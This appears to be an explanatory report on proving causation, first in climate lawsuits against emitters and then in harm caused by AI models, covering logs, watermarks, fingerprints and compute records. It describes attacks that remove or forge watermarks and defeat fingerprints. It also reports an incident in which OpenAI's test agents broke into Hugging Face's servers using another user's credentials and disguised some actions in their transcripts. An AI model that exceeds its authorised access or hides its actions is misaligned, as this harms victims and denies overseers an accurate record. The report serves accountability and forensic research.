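Lliuya disputed how the court's experts had reached their figure, and his own experts had estimated a much higher chance of a flood. Critics of the judgment also object that the court's experts left out floods triggered by falling rock and relied on historical records, even though warming is making the mountains less stable. Lliuya proposed multiplying the result by a "climate factor" of two to four to allow for this.

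The court held that its experts had already taken climate change into account. It added that even with the factor of four, the risk would stay below 5%, which was still too low. If the dispute were only about the factor, this would be a good answer, since four times 1% is only 4%. It's less convincing if the experts were also wrong to leave out rockfalls, because the 1% figure would then be too low. If the true figure were 3%, for example, the factor would raise the risk to 12%. However, the court also rejected the claim that rockfalls were a sufficiently likely threat to the house.

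German judges regularly follow the experts they appoint, so Lliuya would have needed to show a serious flaw in their method. Walker-Crawford and colleagues present the criticism sympathetically, and Walker-Crawford was involved in the case as an independent researcher. They also point out that, on the court's own analysis, people living closer to the river faced a substantially higher risk. A neighbour closer to the river might therefore have got further with the same legal argument.

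The court never assessed the attribution science, though some accounts of the case suggest that the court endorsed it. Lliuya had submitted a peer-reviewed 2021 study by Stuart-Smith and colleagues on how far human-caused warming had made the glacier retreat and increased the flood hazard. The court found no serious threat to the house, so it did not need to test the study. Lexxion concludes that attribution science at this level of detail is still untested in court.

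The court held that RWE's emissions were legally a cause of the danger, but at that stage it was assuming that Lliuya's account of the climate and the lake was true.

The court also left open whether to subtract the risk that would have existed without climate change, for example from an earthquake breaking the dam that holds back the lake. Scientists use the fraction of attributable risk, which is the share of the total risk due to climate change, to make this adjustment. Suppose the chance of a flood were 20%, and 5 percentage points would have existed anyway. The fraction would be three quarters, and a court would have to decide whether to apply RWE's 0.38% to the whole cost of protection or only to three quarters of it.

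### Claims that courts have agreed to hear

Four residents of Pari, a low-lying Indonesian island, are suing the Swiss cement company Holcim over rising seas and a series of floods. As in Lliuya's case, they want compensation in proportion to the company's emissions, which they put at 0.42% of the world's industrial total. They also want the court to order Holcim to cut its emissions.

In December 2025, the Cantonal Court of Zug allowed the case, *Asmania v. Holcim*, to proceed. Holcim had argued that protecting the climate is a job for governments. The court replied that the islanders were relying on existing civil law, which protects individuals from harm, and that they had described identifiable damage of their own. They could still sue even though climate change affects many other people.

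Holcim also argued that its emissions were too small for a ruling to make any difference. The court reasoned that this objection, if valid, would also defeat every national climate policy, since no single country can stop climate change. It rejected the argument that other companies would supply the cement instead, replying that those companies would then have to expect similar lawsuits and that harmful behaviour doesn't become legitimate because others do the same.

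That reply concerned whether the lawsuit was worth hearing, and proving causation will be harder. Suppose warming had raised the sea around Pari by 20 cm. Holcim's 0.42% share would be less than a millimetre, and its lawyers will surely ask which flood such a small rise caused. The claimants can answer, as Lliuya did, that they are asking for only 0.42% of the cost.

The residents' evidence includes Heede's history of Holcim's emissions since 1950, a Global Climate Forum report on sea-level rise around the island, and their own accounts of the damage. The case was heading for hearings on this evidence when Walker-Crawford and colleagues described it in June 2026.

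Hugues Falys, a Belgian farmer, has more detailed records of his losses. He is suing the French oil company TotalEnergies for €135,000 over damage to his farm from extreme weather between 2016 and 2022. He submitted purchase invoices, selling prices and reports on average crop yields to show, for example, what a 2016 storm did to his strawberries and potatoes. To link the weather to climate change, he relies partly on studies by World Weather Attribution, a research group that analyses extreme events soon after they happen. He attributes between 0.82% and 0.9% of historical industrial emissions to TotalEnergies.

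Falys's claim covers losses from both heatwaves and droughts, and the heatwave losses will be easier to link to climate change. Walker-Crawford and colleagues explain that heatwaves are among the easiest events to attribute. Droughts are harder because they also depend on rainfall and on human activities such as clearing forests.

He also wants TotalEnergies to stop investing in new fossil fuel projects and cut its emissions by at least 60% by 2030. The Climate Litigation Database's *Hugues Falys, FIAN, Greenpeace, Ligue des droits humains v. TotalEnergies* records that he and the campaign groups supporting him asked for a penalty of €1 million for each month of delay. At a hearing in December 2025, TotalEnergies denied that it was acting too slowly, according to AFP's *TotalEnergies rejects farmer claims in Belgian climate lawsuit* (2025).

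On 18 March 2026 the commercial court in Tournai declared the case admissible. It held that Falys could sue TotalEnergies, a French company, in Belgium because European Union rules allow a claim in the country where the alleged damage occurred. The court didn't decide whether the company's emissions had caused the losses. It suspended the case until 9 September to wait for a Paris court's decision in another case against TotalEnergies. Clifford Chance's *Belgian court takes interim decision in climate case against TotalEnergies* (2026) notes that the Tournai judges wanted to avoid conflicting rulings but said the French findings would not bind them.

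In summer 2026, the Paris court ruled against TotalEnergies under France's duty of vigilance law, which requires large companies to publish plans for preventing serious harm. According to Verfassungsblog, the company has six months to add to its plan the emissions from customers' use of its products, even if it appeals, and the court will examine the new version from 21 January 2027. TotalEnergies said it would appeal (Asharq Al-Awsat, *TotalEnergies to Appeal French Court Decision Ordering it to Adapt its Business*, July 2026).

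This decision helps Falys on one disputed point, because the judges treated an oil company as responsible for fuel its customers burn. But they were deciding what a company must include in a plan, which doesn't require proof that anyone's emissions damaged a particular farm.

TotalEnergies appealed against the Tournai ruling in June, which moved the Belgian case to the Court of Appeal in Mons, and then asked that court to send the case back. According to newmobility.news' *TotalEnergies makes new move to derail Belgian farmer climate lawsuit* (2026), the company argues that Tournai ruled only on whether it could hear the claim, so a full hearing in Mons would deprive TotalEnergies of its right to have two courts in turn consider the substance. The campaign groups call the request a delaying tactic. As of September 2026, more than two years after Falys brought the case, the Mons court had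 not yet decided where it should continue.

Courts outside Europe have also let unusual climate claims continue. In *Smith v. Fonterra*, a New Zealand court refused to dismiss a claim against several large emitters. The claimant wants them to reduce their emissions and is asking judges to recognise a new tort for environmental damage. The trial is due in April 2027, but proposed legislation could retrospectively cancel such claims before then.

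### The International Court of Justice's opinion

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, settles disputes between countries and gives advisory opinions, which explain the law but are not binding. In 2025 it gave one on countries' obligations over climate change.

The ICJ accepted that the link between one country's actions and climate damage is weaker than the link between a local source of pollution and the damage around it. But it said that the link isn't impossible to prove, and that courts have to consider causation case by case.

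A claimant could cite the ICJ's opinion against a company that says climate causation can never be proved. The opinion offers much less help beyond that, because the court was considering countries' duties under international law and didn't test the evidence for any particular loss. It would not have helped Lliuya show how likely a flood was to reach his house.

The Philippines' Commission on Human Rights had gone further in 2022, criticising courts for using strict causation tests that disregard attribution science. This was a recommendation, and no company had to pay anything as a result.

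### Why American cases turn on federal law

American claimants have sued under many kinds of state tort law, including negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the whole community shares. The companies have mostly responded that state courts shouldn't hear these cases, so judges have spent years on that question and put off considering the scientific evidence.

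The most important example is *Suncor v. Boulder County*. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor Energy and Exxon Mobil, arguing that the companies knowingly contributed to climate change and caused millions of dollars in damage. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed in May 2025 but, according to SCOTUSblog, expressed no opinion on whether Boulder would eventually win.

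The companies then asked the United States Supreme Court to stop the case on the ground of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. They argue that emissions cross state and national borders, so one state's tort law can't govern them. They also say the lawsuits interfere with federal control of foreign policy. The National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term* quotes Suncor complaining that energy companies face numerous suits across the country seeking billions of dollars.

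The concern behind this argument is serious. A jury in Colorado could make companies pay for oil that people burned in Texas or Japan, where governments may have decided that the benefits were worth the pollution. Another state's jury could reach the opposite conclusion about the same oil. Congress or international negotiators can weigh those interests together, but a jury hears only from the parties in one case.

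Boulder answers that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, replaced the rules that federal judges had developed for pollution that crossed state lines, and left states free to apply their own tort law. The companies reject this. According to Legal Planet, a blog on environmental law, the law professor Alejandro Camacho says the Act contains clauses that preserve people's rights under state law. He adds that Congress explicitly stopped states from setting their own emission standards for vehicles, so it could have blocked compensation claims in the same way.

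The federal government supports the companies, and in September 2025 it told the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. The Environmental Protection Agency complicated that argument in February 2026 by withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had been a basis for regulating them under the Act. Boulder can now argue that the government shouldn't use the Act to block state claims while denying that these emissions meet the Act's test for regulation.

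The Supreme Court agreed in February to hear the case, and added the question of whether it had the power to do so. It can usually review a state court's decision only when that decision is final, and Boulder's case hadn't yet gone to trial. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* explains that the justices could therefore dismiss the appeal without ruling on preemption, which would leave that question unsettled for the other state cases.

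Eight of the nine justices heard nearly two hours of argument on 5 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). Reporters disagreed about how it went. A majority seemed sceptical of Boulder, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, wrote that some justices also seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. No decision had been reported by early December.

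A win for the companies could end many similar cases. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) counts more than two dozen, while Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) counts more than 30 pending cases by state, local and tribal governments. If Boulder wins, the case will return to Colorado, where Boulder will still have to prove causation. A four-to-four tie would also leave the Colorado ruling in place. The justices will not decide whether attribution science is reliable.

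The user injured by C's chatbot would have less trouble with this obstacle, because the wrong dose reached one person in one place and courts have long applied state tort law to injuries like that.

### Evidence that companies still dispute

If a case does reach trial, the companies will have substantial objections to the evidence. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that defendants already question both the scientific case for causation and the independence of the experts. In the Holcim case, the claimants' expert on emissions is Heede, whose research began the Carbon Majors database. A court may want somebody else to check his figures, though his role doesn't make them wrong. Walker-Crawford and colleagues found that claimants relied on Carbon Majors figures in nine of the eleven cases they studied.

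Earlier claimants had less data. The Alaskan village of Kivalina sued ExxonMobil and other companies over coastal erosion before the database existed. The village relied on American government data and a report on emissions from large electricity producers, and it didn't present a detailed history of each defendant's emissions.

The link between the weather and the claimant's loss is often harder to prove than the company's emissions. Most studies of economic damage or deaths cover whole regions, and many losses go unrecorded. Doctors rarely list heat as the main cause on a death certificate, for example, so even a good estimate of how many people a heatwave killed may not identify any of them. This is the problem of specific causation, which a more precise figure for the company's emissions does not solve.

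Claimants in poorer countries also have fewer studies to cite. Carbon Brief found in 2024 that 22% of published studies of individual extreme events concerned Europe, while only 1% covered a region that includes northern Africa, most of sub-Saharan Africa and western Asia. Filling such a gap can be expensive. In Lliuya's case, the court sent experts to the Andes to study the risk to a single house.

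The main evidence and how each court has treated it are as follows:

| Evidence | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RWE's 0.38% share of emissions | Hamm | Accepted as large enough for liability in principle |
| Early climate research, as evidence of what RWE could have known | Hamm | Accepted, from the mid-1960s |
| Study linking climate change to the glacier's retreat and the flood hazard | Hamm | Never tested |
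| Court experts' estimate of a 1% flood risk to the house | Hamm | Accepted |
| Lliuya's "climate factor" and evidence on rockfalls | Hamm | Rejected |
| Heede's history of Holcim's emissions | Zug | Not yet tested, though the court held that a 0.42% share doesn't bar the claim |
| Report on sea-level rise around Pari | Zug | Not yet tested |
| Weather studies and farm records in Falys's case | Tournai, now Mons | Not yet tested |
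| Evidence linking a country's emissions to a particular loss | International Court of Justice | Never tested, though the court said that proof of such a link is possible |
| Evidence linking Suncor and Exxon Mobil to damage in Boulder | Colorado courts and US Supreme Court | Never tested |

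## Identifying the model behind an output or action

In an AI case, the parties may dispute which model was involved, whereas nobody in Lliuya's case doubted that RWE had run its own power stations. C may have changed suppliers since the user asked about the medicine, B may have sold C a renamed copy of somebody else's model, and a criminal who used a model in a cyberattack has good reason to hide which one it was.

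### Logs and account records

When C's app sends a question to a model on B's servers, both companies usually log the request. A full log entry includes the time, the customer's account, the model version, the question and answer, and a reference number. If the same reference number appears in both logs, an investigator can tell which model answered the user. Payment details and network addresses then connect the account to a company or person.

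Logs are usually the best evidence because they concern the conversation in dispute, whereas a test of the model mostly shows what it tends to produce. But a company may delete its logs after a few weeks unless the law requires it to keep them, and the company holding them may be the one the user is suing. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may keep no logs.

The model's name in a log can also be misleading. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models with the weights Meta had released. They sent the same prompts to both and found that the answers from 11 of the services followed a different statistical pattern. A host may, for example, compress the weights to save money, and a log that records the model as "Llama" won't necessarily show this. With about ten answers per prompt,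 the test typically caught an alteration 77% of the time.

A company can also edit its logs. To make edits easier to detect, each entry can include a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. Anyone who alters an old entry therefore has to recalculate every later hash. An outside party can detect this if it has a copy of a recent hash.

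### Signed credentials

A company can sign an output with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact content. Content credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, use such signatures mainly for images, video and audio. The signed record accompanies the file and can name the tool that made the file and list later edits.

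A valid signature is strong evidence, but a missing one means very little because screenshots don't preserve the record, many websites remove it, and text copied from a chat window normally has none. A signature also proves only who controlled the key. It would still be valid if C signed a statement that version 2 of B's model wrote the answer when version 3 had written it.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key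 can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens came from them:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of those that come from the favoured lists, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and each list contains half the vocabulary. Ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured tokens. If the answer contains 130, z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a score that high roughly once in 90,000 texts.

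Short answers are harder to trace. If 16 tokens in a 25-token sentence containing "take two tablets every four hours" come from the favoured lists, the share is almost the same as before, but z is only 1.4. The method also relies on the model's choice of words to leave a pattern, and medical facts allow little choice.

Paraphrasing also weakens the pattern. If someone rewrites the 200-token answer so that half of its tokens are effectively random, the expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1, which ordinary text would reach about once in 60 tries. An 800-token text with the same 57.5% share would still score 4.2. In a later study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the mark after strong human paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

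Deliberate attacks can remove watermarks much more effectively than ordinary paraphrasing. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, defeated seven recent methods almost every time, for $0.88 per million tokens. Watermarks can also be forged. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, queried models to learn enough about their watermarks to imitate them with over 80% success, for less than $50. A court should therefore be wary of a watermark if somebody had a reason to frame the developer.

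Google tested a different text watermarking scheme, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). But the software that picks the model's words is what adds this type of watermark. If B downloads A's open-weight model and runs it with other software, the text won't carry A's watermark.

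When a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, a process called distillation, a watermark in those answers can also leave traces in the new model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect these traces in an open-weight model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024). Pan, Liu and colleagues showed that a developer can erase the traces by paraphrasing the training text in a targeted way or by counteracting the watermark as the new model writes (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025).

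### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies the model itself, so an investigator must be able to query the model or examine its weights. A developer can plant a fingerprint during training. For example, it might train its model to answer a meaningless question with a particular unusual word. If another company's chatbot gives that word when asked the same question, the chatbot is probably built on that developer's model, because an unrelated model would be very unlikely to produce it.

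Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse, and the pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). Having many pairs is useful because a developer reveals one each time it uses it in public. Fingerprints are less certain to survive a deliberate attack. Nasery, Contente and colleagues acted as a dishonest company hosting the model and got past all ten fingerprinting methods they attacked while keeping the model useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

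Passive fingerprinting needs no preparation by the developer. Models differ in how they refuse requests, describe themselves and respond to odd questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), in *LLMmap*, trained a classifier on these differences. It identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, using eight questions. Those versions were all known, but an investigator may face a longer list or a model that nobody has catalogued. C's standing instructions to the chatbot can also change how it responds, and C may have updated the model by the time anyone tests it.

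### Tests of whether one model descends from another

If the chatbot turns out to run B's medical model, the user still needs to know whether B built it on A's model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model resembles the original in ways that two separately trained models don't resemble each other.

The tests are very accurate when investigators have both models' weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

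A developer suspected of building on another company's model may refuse to hand over its own model's weights, leaving the investigator with only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how often a suspected descendant chose the same next words as its supposed parent, and compared that with the agreement between unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, so the error rates may differ for a model of that size.

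The order of developer A's training data can provide better evidence. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If A shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should not remember the passages that A's model saw last any better than the rest. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked for this pattern in more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six, a match that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. The test works only if A kept a record of the order.

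A descent test can't show that the model wrote a particular answer. It also can't show who introduced the fault, since the overdose could have come from B's medical texts even if B built its model on A's. Distillation complicates this further, because a model can learn its answers from A's model without containing any of A's weights.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking a flight or changing files on a server. Other people's computers often receive only the action, so there may be no text to examine for a watermark. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system an identifier that others can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed token that links the agent to the person who authorised it and lists what it may do.

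A pharmacy's website could record the token when C's agent orders medicine, and the user would later know whom to ask for the logs. The system depends on honest participation, because a criminal can send out an agent without an identifier, and an agent using someone else's password will appear in the records as that person. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but that wouldn't stop a hacker who bypasses the check.

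### How much a match is worth

Suppose C has gone out of business and left no logs, but its chatbot still runs on an old server. Investigators think that any of 200 base models could be inside, and have no reason to favour one over another. They use a fingerprint test that reports a match 95% of the time for the right model and 1% of the time for a wrong one. If they ran it on all 200 candidates, they could expect these results on average:

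| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| The right model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The 199 wrong models | 1.99 | 197.01 |

The test would produce about 2.94 matches on average, of which only 0.95 would be right. If investigators know only that A's model matched, the chance that it is the right one is 0.95/2.94, or about 32%. **When there are many candidates, a match from a test with a 1% false positive rate can still be wrong two times out of three.** On this evidence alone, the user would not meet the 50% standard.

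Other evidence can change that. Suppose the investigators find that B paid A for technical support, and such a payment is 20 times likelier if B used A's model than if it didn't. The odds after the fingerprint match were 0.95 to 1.99, or about 0.48 to 1. Multiplying by 20 gives about 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. Evidence just over twice as likely if B used A's model would have been enough to raise the probability above 50%.

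The calculation assumes that the new evidence is independent of the first test. A second fingerprint test that relies on the same quirks may repeat the same mistake, especially if the matching model is a close relative of the right one. The probability also depends on how many models the investigators tested. If they tested all 200 and only A's matched, the 199 non-matches would raise the probability to about 90% even without the payment, assuming that the errors are independent and the right model is on the list.

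The starting probability makes a large difference too. If market research showed that 30% of medical chatbots used A's model, the same fingerprint match would raise the probability that this chatbot used it to nearly 98%. A's lawyers would challenge the market research, and a judge might hesitate to base A's liability largely on its model's popularity.

### Getting the evidence before an American jury

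US federal judges screen expert evidence under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether scientists have tested and published the method, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether other experts accept it. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the reliability requirements.

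The fingerprint test in the example could pass this screening because it has a known error rate and a match raises the probability that the chatbot contains A's model from 0.5% to 32%. The jury would still need further evidence to find that it does. An expert could properly tell the jury that a match is 95 times more likely if the chatbot contains A's model than if it does not, but it would be wrong to say that the match is 99% certain.

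According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the federal judiciary, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, either directly or through someone who only ran the system. A claimant might bring a printout from an online model detector, for example. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely stops a witness from testifying that ChatGPT named the culprit. The same gap could let a witness report that a chatbot answered "yes" when asked whether it wrote the text. That answer is poor evidence because a model normally has no record of other users' conversations.

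The committee tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" output that a party offered without an expert. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some doubted that there was yet a problem to solve. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party would have to notify the other side and normally have an expert explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

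The committee didn't recommend adopting the redraft, and planned to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee considers it a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

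Rule 707 would probably not affect the saved conversation with the health chatbot, because the user offers the wrong dose to show what advice C's product gave, not to convince the jury that the dose is correct. The parties would instead dispute whether the conversation is genuine, since anyone can fake a screenshot. OpenAI and Meta have warned that AI forgeries could cause difficulties for American courts, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases have been reported. The obvious check would be to compare the user's copy of the conversation with C's.

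### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face had technical experts and detailed records but couldn't identify the model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight one.

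Both guesses were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking abilities internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with one of its tests, but staff did not at first see a link to Hugging Face.

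The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files from an account on another company's storage service. When asked, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found that storage account, along with the network name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source.

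It is not entirely clear when OpenAI connected its agent to the attack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face's post on 16 July. OpenAI dates its first evidence of a link to 20 July. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack.

The link to OpenAI as a company depended on records from both sides. With more time, Hugging Face or the FBI might have traced the server name to OpenAI, but the name could also have meant that an outsider had gone through a hacked OpenAI machine. The storage account alone would have been weaker evidence, because it belonged to an unconnected user whose credentials the agents had used.

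Almost all the evidence about which models were involved comes from OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI says that an unreleased research model did most of the activity, with a smaller role for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders would have had difficulty identifying the research model with a fingerprint test, because no one outside OpenAI had access to it for comparison.

Outside researchers later checked part of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and estimated that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But OpenAI supplied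 the data, chose the dates the researchers could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published report. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, so METR didn't check how the company had traced the attack to itself.

Even the developer's logs need checking, because METR reports that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A court relying on one agent's transcript would want to compare it with other records of the same events, such as the victim's.

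Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents. American evidence rules generally let claimants use a defendant's own statements against it. A company that discovers a similar incident therefore has a financial reason to stay silent when the victim doesn't know who was responsible. METR acknowledges a related pressure. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and says this affected its editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

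### Building provenance into agents

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that developers should design agents from the start to record who contributed what. The main reason given is that components that are safe separately can cause harm when combined. Suppose C's chatbot becomes an agent that can order medicine, using a dosage calculator from one company and an ordering tool from another. The calculator gives the dose in milligrams, and the ordering tool reads it as a number of tablets. Both tools passed their own safety reviews, so each company can blame the other.

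An ordinary log might show the order without showing which component misread the number. Hu and colleagues want developers to map every component to the party responsible for it before the agent runs, to record each step in a form that shows how it affected the next, and to document what each party could have foreseen. They define a party's causal contribution as:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

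If neutralising the ordering tool's faulty design would cut the agent's chance of ordering an overdose from 12% to 2%, the toolmaker's contribution would be 10 percentage points. This resembles the leave-one-out comparison for Chevron's emissions. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe κ directly, but say investigators could approximate it using good records and replays of events.

They also want the records to be available while the agent is running, so that someone can stop it before it does something irreversible. To test this, they trained monitors to read the first part of an agent's run and predict whether it would fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In web-browsing tasks, for example, an off-target search typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run and signaled a 51% risk of failure.

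That experiment only partly supports the argument, because an early sign of failure isn't necessarily its cause and the monitor doesn't identify who was at fault. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search to the search skill's developer for failing to set limits, but the base model might have chosen the wrong words whatever the limits were. They also say the framework can identify responsible parties even when the records are incomplete, but it can do so only if someone already has a list of who made each component. That list is missing when a criminal downloads an open-weight model.

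A serious objection is that recording and checking every component costs money, which large companies can find more easily than small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is holding agents back more than lack of capability, so better records would speed up adoption. That may be true of the market as a whole, but it doesn't help a small developer that can't afford the system. Reading the records also takes a lot of work. METR's reviewers had so many long transcripts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

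Hu and colleagues' replies to critics don't deal with privacy. A complete record of C's chatbot would contain the illnesses and medicines of thousands of people, most of whom will never sue anyone. An agent's record can also include passwords and other people's files. Hugging Face saw an advantage in analysing its attack logs with a model on its own computers, because it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

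C could reduce the privacy risk by not keeping the medical details. For each answer, it could store only the time, the model version and a hash of the conversation mixed with a random code, and give the user the full text and the code. If the user later sued, anyone could check that the text matched the hash. This works poorly for agents, because the user may never have seen the steps that caused the harm and so would have no copy of them.

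## Records of compute, training and later changes

InfluenceMap can estimate Chevron's emissions because Chevron has published how much oil it produced. AI developers publish no comparable figure. The closest measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips and often involves a supplier who bills the developer, so it leaves records outside the developer's files.

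### Estimating compute

The European Commission enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieved. Suppose A's cloud supplier has invoices for 4,000 chips over 45 days. If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and averaged 40% of that rate, A used about 6.2 × 10^24 operations.

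The other method starts from the model, and works for many large language models of the standard design:

compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If A says its model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6.3 × 10^24. The close match supports A's account. If the invoices covered only a tenth of that compute, an investigator should ask whether A used other hardware or secretly started from another company's model.

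Small jobs are much harder to spot. Suppose B fine-tuned A's model on 200 million tokens of medical text. By the same formula, that took about 8.4 × 10^19 operations, which eight of A's chips could finish in about seven and a half hours. B's invoice would look like those of many other customers.

### Tracing the customer and the chips

A cloud company knows who rented its chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer trained on them. The customer may also be a shell company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do, and report some of those that train large models. Cloud companies keep billing records even without such a rule. Neither the rule nor the billing records would help much in tracing a developer that owns its data centres.

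Location checks could show where the chips are. A server at a known location sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 400 km away. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key.

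In December 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced optional software for tracking chips, and American lawmakers introduced a bill that year to require location checks on exported chips. The main purpose of this tracking is to catch smugglers. In a lawsuit, a location record might help to show which company's data centre held the chips, but it wouldn't show which model was trained on them.

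### Proving that a training run produced a model

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to connect a training run to a particular file of weights, which an invoice can't do. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between. A checker later picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and sees whether it arrives at the next saved weights.

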